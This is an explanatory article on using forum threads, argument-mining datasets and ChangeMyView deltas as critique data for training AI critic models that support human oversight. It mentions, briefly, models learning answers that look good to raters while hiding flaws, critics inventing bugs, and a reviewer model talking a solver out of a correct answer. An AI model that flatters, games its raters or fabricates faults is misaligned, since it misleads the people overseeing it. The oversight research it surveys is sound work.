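# Mining disagreement and correction in discussion threads as critique data for AI oversight

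## What oversight needs from critiques, and what a thread can supply

AI oversight means checking and correcting what an AI system does, including on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. One tool for this is a critique, a text that describes what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it. A critic model is a language model trained to write critiques of other texts, including other models' outputs. Critic models need examples to learn from, and people write something close to these every day when they correct each other on forums, question-and-answer sites, wikis and social media. These corrections are plentiful, though often wrong, and they are organic data, meaning text people wrote for their own purposes and not on commission as training data.

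### Why overseers want critiques

Developers train chat models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then training the model towards the answers that rate well. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, the model may learn to give answers that look good but contain flaws the raters miss.

The proposed solution relies on the fact that a bug in a program is easier to confirm than to find. A rater who would never have spotted the bug may be able to confirm it in a minute once someone points to the line. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies this idea by defining a critique as a claim plus a "witness", meaning enough evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, for a verifier to evaluate the claim. The critique is valid only if the verifier upholds the claim.

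Earlier proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, relied on the same asymmetry. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) gave the first full statement of the idea for critiques, supported by an experiment on people. The task was to summarise what a passage contains on one topic. Contractors paid by the hour wrote questions, summaries and critiques over three rounds of collection. The researchers then fine-tuned a large language model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) using this data, which included about 15,000 critiques of topic summaries.

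Next they tested whether the model's critiques helped people. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a contractor, and one the same contractor wrote to mislead, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labellers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could think of, either unaided or while shown eight model-written critiques, minus any duplicates. Those shown the model's critiques could adopt one with a click and edit it. The three kinds of summary, with and without help, made six conditions, and a different labeller took each one.

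Labellers shown eight ready-made critiques wrote about 50% more critiques than labellers working alone. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, against 54% without help. These increases alone don't show that the help worked, because labellers may have just accepted bad critiques. The planted flaws address this problem, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them and could check whether labellers had found it. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without (each ±5 points). The same writers judged 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

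That gain is real, but the task was easy. The labellers needed ten minutes at most to judge a summary, and even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also note that where nobody has the ground truth, a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one, which matters a great deal for mined data.

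Later work with stronger critics ran into that problem. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique computer code. These critics caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they also invented bugs and nitpicked much more. Contractors working with a critic invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replaced the human with a weaker model that judged a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairings where it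 didn't help, the judges checked less after a critic was added. Five pairings is a small sample, but the conditions make sense, because a critic no more reliable than its reader has little to offer, and a reader who accepts criticism without checking it will also accept the critic's mistakes.

### What critiques cost, and why threads look free

Good critiques take a lot of paid work. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each one. To collect critiques of video captions for *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) selected the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and gave them a month of paid training. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries and assigned three to five to each task. They kept only the three who agreed most, because the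 outliers tended to be mistaken. Even a paid critique may therefore be wrong, and checking it means paying for more annotation.

Human critiques are therefore scarce. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge other models' answers. It had human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 training examples, and all of those critiques came from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 examples had only a label for the better of two answers. Such a label is a poor substitute for a critique because a model choosing between two options can pick the right one for a bad reason, and training that rewards the pick also rewards the bad reason.

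By comparison, a forum thread looks like an easy source of critiques. Someone who cares about the subject has already read the claim and written an objection, and other readers have voted on it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) listed several existing datasets of disagreement from Twitter and Reddit in their survey of related work, and Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, used forum replies alongside critiques commissioned at $8 each. It is unclear whether such threads are legally free to use. Reddit is suing Anthropic over scraping, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that the judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement.

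### One thread, taken apart

In an invented thread on a cooking forum, someone writes that cooked rice is fine on the counter overnight because it cools quickly and reheating it until it steams kills anything that has grown. A second user replies that reheating kills the bacteria but leaves a toxin that some of them make in warm rice, and that this toxin survives boiling. The reply gets 41 upvotes to the post's 12. The first user edits the post to recommend putting rice in the fridge within an hour and adds underneath, "You're right, I'd only thought about the bacteria."

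The first user is the original poster, the person whose post opens a thread. The post's claim would take the place of the model's answer in training data. The reply is a rebuttal, which is a reply that argues against a claim, rightly or wrongly. It is also a correction, because it identifies a real error. The votes record what passing readers thought of the reply. The edit shows that the text changed after the reply, and the last comment is a concession, a statement by the person rebutted that the rebuttal is wholly or partly right.

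This thread is a good illustration because all the signs in it point the same way, but that also makes it a poor guide to the rest of the forum. Anyone who mines threads for critiques needs to ask whether a reply disagrees, whether it is right, and whether it changed anything. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, as the following four replies to the same post, also invented, show.

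| Reply to the rice post | Disagrees? | Right? | Changed anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toxin survives reheating | Yes | Yes | Yes, the poster edits the advice |
| A full pot stays warm for hours, so "it cools quickly" is wrong too | Yes | Yes | No, the poster has stopped reading |
| Nobody should ever reheat rice | Yes | No | Yes, the poster deletes the reheating instructions |
| Agreed, and spreading it on a tray cools it faster | No | Yes | Yes, the poster adds the tip |

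The second row is common in real data. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that users updated at most 27.4% of the answers that commenters had flagged as out of date. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites a lower figure for comments in general, which were followed by edits on only 4.6% of answers. Many critiques change nothing even in code review, which is built for acting on criticism. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer tuned to post only comments worth reading, and OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Labelling the other 47.3% as bad critiques would be a mistake, because although some were surely wrong, others may have been right about something the programmer didn't think worth fixing.

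The third row has a close parallel among language models. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examines pipelines in which one model solves a problem, a second reviews the solution, and the first revises it. In one transcript, the solver correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer called the reasoning flawed and cited a theorem about the nine-point circle to support a smaller number, and the solver changed its answer to 7. A miner who judged critiques by whether the answer changed would have labelled this objection a success. The researchers picked this case because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often reviewers talk solvers out of correct answers.

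### What a filter lets through

No sign in a thread settles whether a reply is right, so mining means filtering for replies that show some mark of quality, in the hope that most of them are corrections. The usual measure of success is precision, the share of kept items that are the kind the filter was meant to find.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disagreeing replies, 300 are real corrections. A filter keeps 60% of the corrections and 20% of the other replies, so it is three times as likely to keep a correction as any other reply. It keeps 180 corrections and 140 other replies, a precision of only 56%, because the other replies outnumbered the corrections to begin with. On a forum where only 100 of the 1,000 were corrections, the same filter would keep 60 corrections and 180 other replies, a precision of 25%. To reach 90% precision on the original set without losing any more corrections,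 it could let through only 20 of the 700 other replies, or about 3%.

Fine-tuning a critic on those 320 replies teaches it to produce the reply that went with each claim, and nothing in the data marks which 140 were wrong. The errors won't be random, because a bad reply gets through a filter by looking like a correction. A capable model might partly overcome random noise, but these 140 replies would teach the critic to describe nonexistent errors convincingly. All 320 replies disagree with the claims they answer, so the critic also never sees a claim accepted and will tend to find fault with whatever it reads.

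Cen and colleagues measured something close to this. They had a language model degrade experts' critiques of video captions in controlled ways, then trained on the degraded versions. Some of the changes resembled bad forum replies, such as replacing a true point with a false one or inventing a fault in a caption that had none. Training on these inaccurate critiques lowered the model's score for writing critiques from 41.7 to 21.9, and its accuracy at telling a corrected caption from the flawed original from 89.8% to 47.1%, slightly below chance. The scores fell less with critiques that left out a needed correction (to 28.7 and 56.6%), and less still with critiques that named the fault without the fix (to 32.9 and 67.2%). The critique score is a crude measure, since it counts overlap in wording with an expert's critique, and a set that is 44% bad should do less damage than one degraded throughout.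 Still, the ordering suggests that when mining threads, it matters more to keep false corrections out than to capture every true one.

How much precision is enough depends on what the critiques are for. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing a person one finding:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the critic is exactly as reliable as its training data, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. At 56% precision, a correct finding has to save about 26 minutes for the comment to be worth reading. At 90%, it has to save about 12. For automated checks during training, the same researchers accept more false alarms in exchange for catching more errors. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how many problems their critic listed, but they said they did not know what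 balance was best for training.

### Two aims

Mined threads could serve two aims in oversight, and a dataset might serve one well and the other badly. The first is accurate criticism, where a critic finds the errors in flawed answers and leaves sound answers alone. The second is well-judged concession, where a model concedes when a rebuttal is right and holds its position when the rebuttal is wrong.

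The second is easy to get wrong because good and bad concessions look the same from the outside. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to criticism of their scientific answers, includes a chemistry question where the user only asks the model to verify its reasoning. The model rechecks, finds its mistake and corrects the answer. If the first answer had been right, the same change would have been the failure researchers call sycophancy. In the filtering example, a model that learned to concede to all 320 replies would be wrong 140 times. The original poster's response is a limited guide to which concessions are right, since people sometimes give in to bad arguments and often ignore good ones.

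## Forum arguments labelled by annotators: agreement, attack and weak points

The simplest way to find out whether a reply disagrees with a post is to have someone read both and label the reply. Argument mining is the automatic detection of claims, premises and the relations of support and attack between them. Researchers in this field have built datasets from such labels for more than a decade, often using political arguments on forums. These datasets contain many thousands of real rebuttals, and some also record which sentence each rebuttal targets.

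### From a thread to a map of arguments

*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, splits argument mining into extracting the parts of an argument and then predicting how they relate. In the rice thread, a program would first cut the original post into segments, discard any that contain no argument, such as a greeting, and sort the rest into claims and premises. "Cooked rice is fine on the counter overnight" is a claim because it states the poster's position, and "It cools quickly" is a premise because it gives a reason to believe the claim. The program would then decide which segments are related, within the post and across replies, and mark each link as support or attack.

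In *Argument Undermining*, Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021) distinguish attacks on an argument's claim, on one of its premises, and on the reasoning that leads from the premises to the claim. The reply that a full pot stays warm for hours attacks a premise. The toxin reply attacks the reasoning, since it accepts that reheating kills the bacteria but denies that this makes the rice safe. An annotator would probably mark "Nobody should ever reheat rice" as an attack too, and it would look the same on the finished map as the two correct replies.

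### Does the reply disagree?

The Internet Argument Corpus, which Walker, Tree and colleagues (2012) introduced in *A Corpus for Research on Deliberation and Debate*, was one of the first large collections. Its second version, which UC Santa Cruz distributes, has about 414,000 posts from the site 4forums, 65,000 from ConvinceMe and 3,000 from CreateDebate. The labels cover each discussion's topic, the side people take and, for 4forums, the character of the responses. Early classifiers for agreement in online debates used surface features such as a post's opening words and repeated exclamation marks. They got about 65% right on data split evenly between agreement and disagreement, where guessing would get 50%.

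Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues (2021) labelled their data more carefully in *DEBAGREEMENT*. They collected pairs of comments and replies from five Reddit forums, covering Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. The 529 annotators took training courses and a test on 74 pairs that the researchers had labelled themselves. Three to five annotators then labelled each pair as agree, neutral, disagree or unsure. The researchers dropped the "unsure" pairs and those with too little agreement, which left 42,894 of the original 49,140. Annotators were unanimous on only 33% of the pairs, so it is often unclear even whether a reply disagrees.

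The researchers also left out every comment containing a link. That would be a serious loss in critique data, because forum users often back up corrections with links, though it may be harmless for studying polarisation.

The fine-tuned language models chose the right label for 62% to 64% of pairs, at least 22 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label. One of them was BERT, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it. When BERT labelled a reply as disagreement, it was right 64% of the time. It did worst on neutral replies, which include those that agree with part of a comment and dispute the rest. In one example, a commenter says the British government has nothing against immigrants personally and only panders to xenophobic voters. Another user accepts that the government knows the country needs immigrants, but points out that Theresa May made their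 lives harder than pandering required. Annotators labelled this reply neutral, and BERT labelled it agreement. It is a good critique, with a specific objection and a reason, but anyone who collected only the "disagree" pairs would miss it.

On the Brexit forum, BERT got 62.4% right when it saw both the comment and the reply, and 60.7% when it saw only the reply. It was mostly recognizing the wording of disagreement, which doesn't require knowing what the reply disagrees with. Judging whether a correction is right requires reading the comment it corrects.

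### Which claim does the reply answer?

A critic model also has to identify which part of a post is supposed to be wrong. In *AMPERSAND*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and colleagues (2020) tried to link individual claims across posts in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Annotators marked 1,205 claims, 1,536 premises and the links between them in 112 threads. Their agreement was 0.61 on whether a link existed and 0.63 on its type, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

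Finding links between posts is difficult because a claim in one post could in principle answer anything in another. Annotators found a real link in only 3.2% of the 26,695 possible pairs across posts. With so few labelled examples, the researchers turned to Reddit's quote feature, which lets a user copy a sentence from someone's post and respond underneath. This gave them 97,636 pairs of quotes and responses. They fine-tuned BERT on these pairs, then on the annotated threads. They also trained a model to pick out the sentences in a post that people were likely to respond to, which cut the number of pairs to consider.

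The full system found 74% of the real links across posts, but only 17.5% of the links it predicted were real. If it had linked every possible pair, 5% would have been real. Someone using the system to mine threads would therefore mostly collect pairs of statements with no real link between them. The system predicted only whether a link existed, not its type, because most links between posts were attacks.

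### Choosing what to attack

In *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) studied the first half of criticism, finding the weak point, on a much larger scale. They considered labelling by hand, and an undergraduate went through 100 ChangeMyView comments that contained no quotes, marking the sentences each one attacked. This took two and a half minutes per comment, and a co-author's labels differed. Automatic matching by shared words or similar meaning couldn't reproduce the human labels either.

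The researchers used quotes to identify attacked sentences, as Chakrabarty and colleagues had. A sentence from the post counted as attacked if a commenter quoted it, or if a sentence in the comment repeated at least four of its significant words. This misses attacks that paraphrase the post, but the researchers preferred missing some attacks to including false ones. When they checked 500 comments, people had quoted a sentence purely to agree with it in only 0.4% of cases. Quoting is therefore an excellent sign of disagreement on a forum where people come to argue, though it would probably be less reliable on one where people also quote each other to say thanks.

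The resulting dataset has 43,160 posts with at least one attacked sentence, and commenters attacked about 29% of the sentences in them. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the comment, or a later one beneath it, won a delta, which ChangeMyView users give to comments that changed their view. They excluded comments with more than three quotes from the successful attacks because it would be unclear which attack had worked.

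Two of the researchers read 156 attacks to see what the objections were. Only 12% were objections that the attacked sentence was false. The most common objection, at 19%, was that the sentence was true but didn't support the main claim. Others were that it ignored cases pointing the other way (18%) or had exceptions (17%). These critiques are useful for oversight because a fact-checker would miss most of the problems they raise, but for the same reason a fact-checker couldn't confirm most of them.

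The researchers then measured which features of a sentence were associated with attacks. They reported odds ratios adjusted for the subject of the post, so 1.26 means the odds are 26% higher for sentences with the feature. The second column below compares successful attacks with unsuccessful ones.

| Feature of the sentence | Odds ratio for being attacked | Odds ratio for the attack succeeding |
|---|---|---|
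| Asks why or how | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| Negative in tone | 1.34 | No clear effect |
| Hypothetical ("if", "unless") | 1.29 | No clear effect |
| Says what people should do | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Gives a definition | No clear effect | 1.32 |
| Tells a personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 |

They also matched sentences to statements on Kialo, a site where users build trees of arguments for and against a position. Sentences that resembled Kialo statements with many responses were more likely to be attacked, and those attacks were more likely to succeed.

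Commenters seem to choose their targets badly. They tend to attack negative sentences, which are no easier to refute, and avoid citations and personal stories, where attacks succeed slightly more often. Jo and colleagues suggest that people change their minds when someone undermines a fact they thought they had evidence for. Another explanation is that only commenters who know the subject challenge citations, and they would have done well anyway. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the commenter's skill or reputation, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

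A critic trained to predict attacks would learn the commenters' habits. It would challenge statements containing "should" or "if" and tend to leave citations unchallenged. This is a problem when checking language models, which sometimes invent their sources.

Finally, the researchers tested whether a model could pick out the sentences that commenters attack. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features like those above, and BERT, which works from the text itself. Three undergraduates also each read 100 posts and chose sentences to attack. The scores below show how often the first choice was a sentence that commenters had attacked, or had attacked successfully.

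| Who or what chose | First choice attacked | First choice attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.9% | 18.9% |
| Longest sentence | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| Logistic regression | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| BERT | 49.6% | 28.3% |
| Undergraduates | 51.7% | 27.8% |

Jo and colleagues conclude that BERT does about as well as laypeople on successful attacks and significantly worse on attacks in general. The second conclusion looks weak, because the gap of about two points is no bigger than the uncertainty in the score of the students who served as laypeople. More importantly, neither did well. Choosing the longest sentence gets most of the way to BERT's score on attacks in general, and the students beat that method by only nine points. The labels partly explain the low scores, because a sentence that no commenter quoted may still be weak, and a student who spotted a real flaw in one would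 have scored zero for it. Matching a layperson is therefore a modest result here, and it doesn't show how either BERT or the students would compare with someone who knew the subject.

### Writing the counterargument

A critic has to explain what is wrong with an argument as well as find its weak point. Alshomary and colleagues extended Jo and colleagues' dataset with the text that commenters wrote under each quote. This gave 111,900 examples, each with an argument, a weak premise and a counterargument. They treated a premise as weak if someone had quoted it. One model ranked the premises of a post by weakness, and its first choice matched a quoted sentence 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for Jo and colleagues' BERT. A second model, an early version of OpenAI's GPT, then wrote an attack on the premises ranked weakest.

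They judged the output in two ways, which gave opposite results. The first measured overlap in wording with what real commenters had written, and an older system by Xinyu Hua and Lu Wang did clearly better. For the second, three people with editorial experience scored 100 examples from 1 to 5 and preferred the new system on every measure. It scored 2.65 for "correctness" to the older system's 1.81, but "correctness" meant that the text was relevant to the argument and disagreed with it, so a false counterargument could have scored 5. The texts were often barely coherent, and one reply to a post defending income inequality included the words "if you are poor but poor you have no incentive to live".

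In *Argue with Me Tersely*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2023) aimed to generate one-sentence rebuttals. They hired 24 annotators with debating experience to select sentences from ChangeMyView replies that countered a quoted statement. Two annotators read each example and a third settled disagreements, which arose in about 30% of the dataset. This produced 31,197 pairs of arguments and counterarguments. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on instructions about arguing, including some for pointing out logical errors. They then prompted it to look for factual errors, logical fallacies and confirmation bias, and used a filter to pick the best of its attempts.

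Human judges ranked this system's output first 62% of the time, against 27% for the next best. They also rated each sentence for grammar, appropriateness, richness, logic and persuasiveness. ChatGPT scored whether the output took the opposite side and made sense. A third score came from the same filter the system used to choose its answers, so its win on that score means little. None of these scores measured whether the rebuttals were true. The model was prompted to find factual errors, but nobody checked whether the errors it reported were real.

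More recent work has added evidence to the arguments and used language models as judges. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) used both human and model judges, and describes the evaluation of counterarguments as "inherently subjective". Persuasiveness is subjective, but the accuracy of the evidence is less so, because someone could look it up.

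Language models may not be much help with that part yet. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) examined how well frontier models judge machine debates using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. The judges often agreed strongly with each other, partly because models from the same family tend to agree. But accuracy estimates based on that agreement didn't reliably match the official scores. The mismatch was worst for the maxim of quality, which is to say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.

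### How newer models do

Language models have made labelling much easier. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) had several models sort arguments by whether they supported or opposed a thesis, with no training for the task. GPT-5.2 got 91.9% right on arguments from debate websites. On a harder set of sentences, many of which weren't arguments, it got 78.0%, compared with 68.5% for an earlier combination of BERT and GPT-4. Its mistakes included missing criticism that the writer had only implied. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models now lead on the standard datasets.

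Scores are much lower when a model has to map a whole argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 argument tasks. With a plain prompt, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.35 out of 1 on the mining tasks. The scoring is strict, since a model asked to find the segments of an argument gets credit only for exact matches. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) identifies finding the segments as the main bottleneck, ahead of classifying them or their relations. Finding segments is less of a problem when mining critiques, because the boundaries of a quoted sentence and the reply beneath it are already marked.

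Unspoken disagreement is even harder to detect. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on dialogues in which people working together disagree without realising it or saying so. Every model scored higher when given multiple-choice questions about how the participants would behave instead of a direct request, but the scores stayed low. Stronger models have come out since then, so these results probably understate what a miner could do now. The classifier is no longer the main obstacle for open disagreement, which is most of what a miner would want from a forum.

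### An attack is not yet a correction

The labels record what a reply attacks but not whether the attack is sound, and a better classifier can't fix that. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, someone claims that the biggest threat to global stability comes from the political fringes, because it has been like that in the past. One reply is "The only constant is change", and another is that the past has nothing to do with the present. The labels correctly mark the first as an attack on the claim and the second as an attack on the reasoning. Neither is a good argument, since the first is a slogan and the second is false as a general statement, but a critic trained on these labels would learn to imitate both.

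In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 disagreeing replies were real corrections. A perfect disagreement classifier would keep all 1,000, so only 30% of the critique data would be corrections. In *DEBAGREEMENT*, 64% of the replies that the BERT model labelled as disagreement actually disagreed. A classifier with that precision would lower the share of corrections to about 19%, assuming that the wrongly labelled replies contained none.

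It would help to have annotators label whether each reply is right, but that is much harder. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues gave their annotators introductory courses on the politics they would be reading about. Such courses don't equip someone to judge who is right in an argument about Brexit, though they may be enough to follow it. To judge many of the objections Jo and colleagues found, such as that a true statement doesn't support the conclusion, annotators would have to work through the argument, and they might still disagree with each other.

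Training a critic also requires examples of text it should leave alone, and the closest available here are the 71% of sentences that nobody attacked. Some of those contain errors that no commenter noticed, and training a critic to pass over them would teach it to miss the same errors.

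## The ChangeMyView delta as a label for a successful rebuttal

On ChangeMyView, the person who posted an opinion awards a delta to a comment that changes their mind. An outside annotator couldn't supply this label, because only the poster knows whether their mind changed. Researchers have used deltas to study persuasion for a decade. Someone training a critic would want a delta to mean that the comment was also right.

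### The forum and its rules

ChangeMyView opened on Reddit in January 2013. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) introduced the dataset that later studies still use and describes the forum's rules at the time. Anyone who posts an opinion must accept that they may be wrong, or want help changing their view. They must explain their reasons in at least 500 characters and then talk to the people who reply. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) reports that they must join the discussion within three hours. Moderators also enforce rules against low-effort replies, such as a link with no argument.

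When a comment changes the original poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard of users' totals. Other users can give deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster.

These rules fix some of the problems with ordinary threads. A post has to contain reasons, so commenters have something specific to rebut, and the poster has agreed in advance to acknowledge a successful rebuttal. The explanation is also useful because it should identify which point was persuasive. However, the leaderboard encourages commenters to aim for deltas, and a bad argument that persuades someone earns a delta just as a good one does.

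Deltas are also rare. In the data from 2013 to 2015, Nabhani and colleagues counted 11,643 of them among 1,017,724 comments, or about one in every 87.

### Pairing winners with losers

Tan and colleagues collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They looked for patterns in 18,363 threads containing about 1.1 million posts and comments, and held out 2,263 threads from roughly the last four months for testing.

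Comparing all the winning comments with all the others would partly show which posters are easy to persuade. The researchers therefore compared comments within a thread. For each challenger who won a delta, they found the unsuccessful challenger in the same thread whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, after removing common words such as "the" and "but":

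Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two replies. The index is the number of words the replies share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose the rice post had appeared on ChangeMyView, and the winning reply was "Reheating kills the bacteria but leaves the toxin". Without the common words, five remain: reheating, kills, bacteria, leaves and toxin. One losing reply, "Reheating turns the bacteria into a toxin", has four words left, three of which are also in the winning reply. The two replies use six different words between them, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. Another losing reply, "Bacteria multiply during slow cooling", shares only "bacteria" with the winner out of eight different words, so the index is 1/8, or 0.125. The method would pair the winner with the first losing reply.

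That reply is false, and the one about slow cooling is true, but the index compares only vocabulary. If the false reply had convinced the poster, the two comments would still have formed a pair, with the labels swapped.

Tan and colleagues dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words, which removed trivial cases such as clarifying questions. They used only threads with at least ten challengers and required at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably read some of the losing arguments. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

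Within a pair, the post and the poster are the same and the topic is similar, so the winner can't have won just because the poster was unusually open-minded. Length, order of arrival, the commenter's skill and the quality of the reasoning can still differ. The researchers deliberately left the quality of the reasoning aside to study phrasing. They didn't have enough data to match pairs on both topic and length, so they ran an extra test in which they cut the longer opening reply to the length of the shorter one.

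### What went with winning

Longer replies won more often, and always picking the longer opening reply identified the winner about 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved on this with "interplay features", which measure how much a reply's vocabulary overlaps with the original post's. The most predictive feature was the proportion of content words a reply shared with the post. Winning replies shared a smaller proportion, perhaps because they brought in something new, but they matched the post more closely on common words such as "the" and "of".

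| What the program used | Opening reply | Opening replies cut to equal length | All the challenger's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | about 60% | 50% | about 66% |
| Interplay with the post | about 65% | about 64% | about 71% |

The interplay features still predict success when length can't, so they aren't just a proxy for length. But 65% accuracy is modest when guessing gets 50%.

Winning replies also contained more links, even relative to their length, used calmer words, and hedged more. The links are encouraging for anyone training a critic model, since good corrections often cite something, but the researchers counted links without checking whether the linked pages supported the argument.

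In threads that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early arrivals also did better among people commenting on the forum for the first time, which suggests the advantage isn't only due to more skilled regulars seeing posts sooner. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six times or more won a delta.

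More challengers made it more likely that one of them would change the poster's view, with diminishing returns. But when Tan and colleagues compared exchanges of similar length under a single opening reply, those with one challenger changed the poster's view more often than those with several.

About 70% of the active threads, meaning those with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, ended without a delta. It was hard to predict which posters would change their views. In a pilot study, people who read two posts and guessed which author would do so did no better than chance. A classifier scored 0.54 on a similar task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

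Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes success. A calm comment with three links may earn a delta because its author knows the subject, in which case adding links to a weak comment wouldn't help.

### What a delta certifies

A delta records that the original poster said their view had changed. It doesn't record how much. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish a full reversal, where the poster abandons the original view, from a modification, where they qualify it, and from a concession, where they grant a good point without really changing their mind. The author of the rice post could reply to the toxin comment in any of these ways:

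- "I was wrong, rice should never sit out overnight."
- "An hour or two is fine, but overnight isn't."
- "Good point about the toxin, but the risk is so small that I'll carry on."

Any of these replies might come with a delta, and all would produce the same label. If the poster gave the first reply, someone collecting training data could reasonably treat the toxin comment as a rebuttal of the whole post, but in the third the poster accepts one fact and keeps the conclusion. The poster's explanation would usually show which case applies, and a language model could probably sort them, but a dataset that keeps only the delta loses this information.

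Even a full reversal doesn't show that the comment was right. The poster may have believed a false statistic in the comment, or started with a true belief but weak reasons for it. ChangeMyView posters have volunteered to be persuaded, so they are useful for studying persuasion but aren't necessarily good judges of evidence.

A missing delta is even weaker evidence of a reply's quality than an awarded one. The poster may have stopped reading, or may already have given a delta to someone who made the same point earlier. Tan and colleagues print a pair of replies to a post arguing that people should be free to drive at any speed that isn't reckless. One commenter asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. The other asked the poster to imagine cars doing 35 and 65 miles per hour in the same lane, and won the delta. Both objections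 are sensible, but a critic trained to prefer winning replies to losing ones would learn to avoid the question about courts.

*What Changed Your Mind* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the researchers thought the better argument lost. The poster had claimed that abortion is not a women's rights issue. The researchers judged that the losing side, which wrote 15 sentences to the winner's 5, had far more evidence, and they attributed its loss to the poster's preconceptions. Other readers might disagree about which argument was stronger, especially on abortion, but that possibility is also a reason not to let one poster decide.

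If deltas were used to filter the 1,000 replies in the earlier example, 90% precision would require posters to be 21 times as likely to award a delta to a correction as to any other reply. Posters may well favour corrections, but a factor of 21 is a lot to expect when their decisions depend partly on who replied first. Measuring the actual ratio would require fact-checking a sample of replies that earned deltas and replies that didn't, which Tan and colleagues didn't do.

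Fact-checking wouldn't help with many posts on the forum. OpenAI (2024), in the safety report on its o1 model, illustrates the forum with a post arguing that visitors should take their shoes off by default, which nobody can settle by looking up the answer. On such a question, a changed mind may be about the best available evidence of a good argument, and a critic could still learn from it how to raise a consideration the poster had missed. The delta would be the wrong label for the toxin reply, where the facts are available.

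The delta looks more promising for the other aim, teaching models to concede. Each delta comes with a person's account of changing their mind in public, which is rare in writing. But a model that copied these posters would also copy their mistakes, both conceding when they shouldn't and refusing to concede when they should.

### Language models on the same pairs

Modern language models understand arguments far better than a program that counts shared words, but in published tests so far, their gains in predicting deltas have been small or hard to trust. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, gave Tan and colleagues' 807 test pairs to five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked to choose between the two messages in a pair, the models tended to pick the second regardless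 of its content. The researchers therefore had the models score each message separately from 1 to 10 and predicted that the higher-scoring message would win.

They then tried a version in which the models also read the original post. In another version, the models analysed the message for six rhetorical strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation, distracting the reader and justifying a claim, and scored each one. Finally, they trained a small neural network to combine those scores.

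| Method | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Score the message alone | 54–57% |
| Score the message with the original post | 59–62% |
| Average the six strategy scores | 61–63% |
| Combine the strategy scores with a trained network | 61–65% |

The best result, 64.5% with o3, is about what Tan and colleagues' interplay features achieved on opening replies ten years earlier. Much stronger models now exist and may do better, but there is probably a ceiling because a delta depends partly on things outside the text of the two comments, such as whether the poster was still reading.

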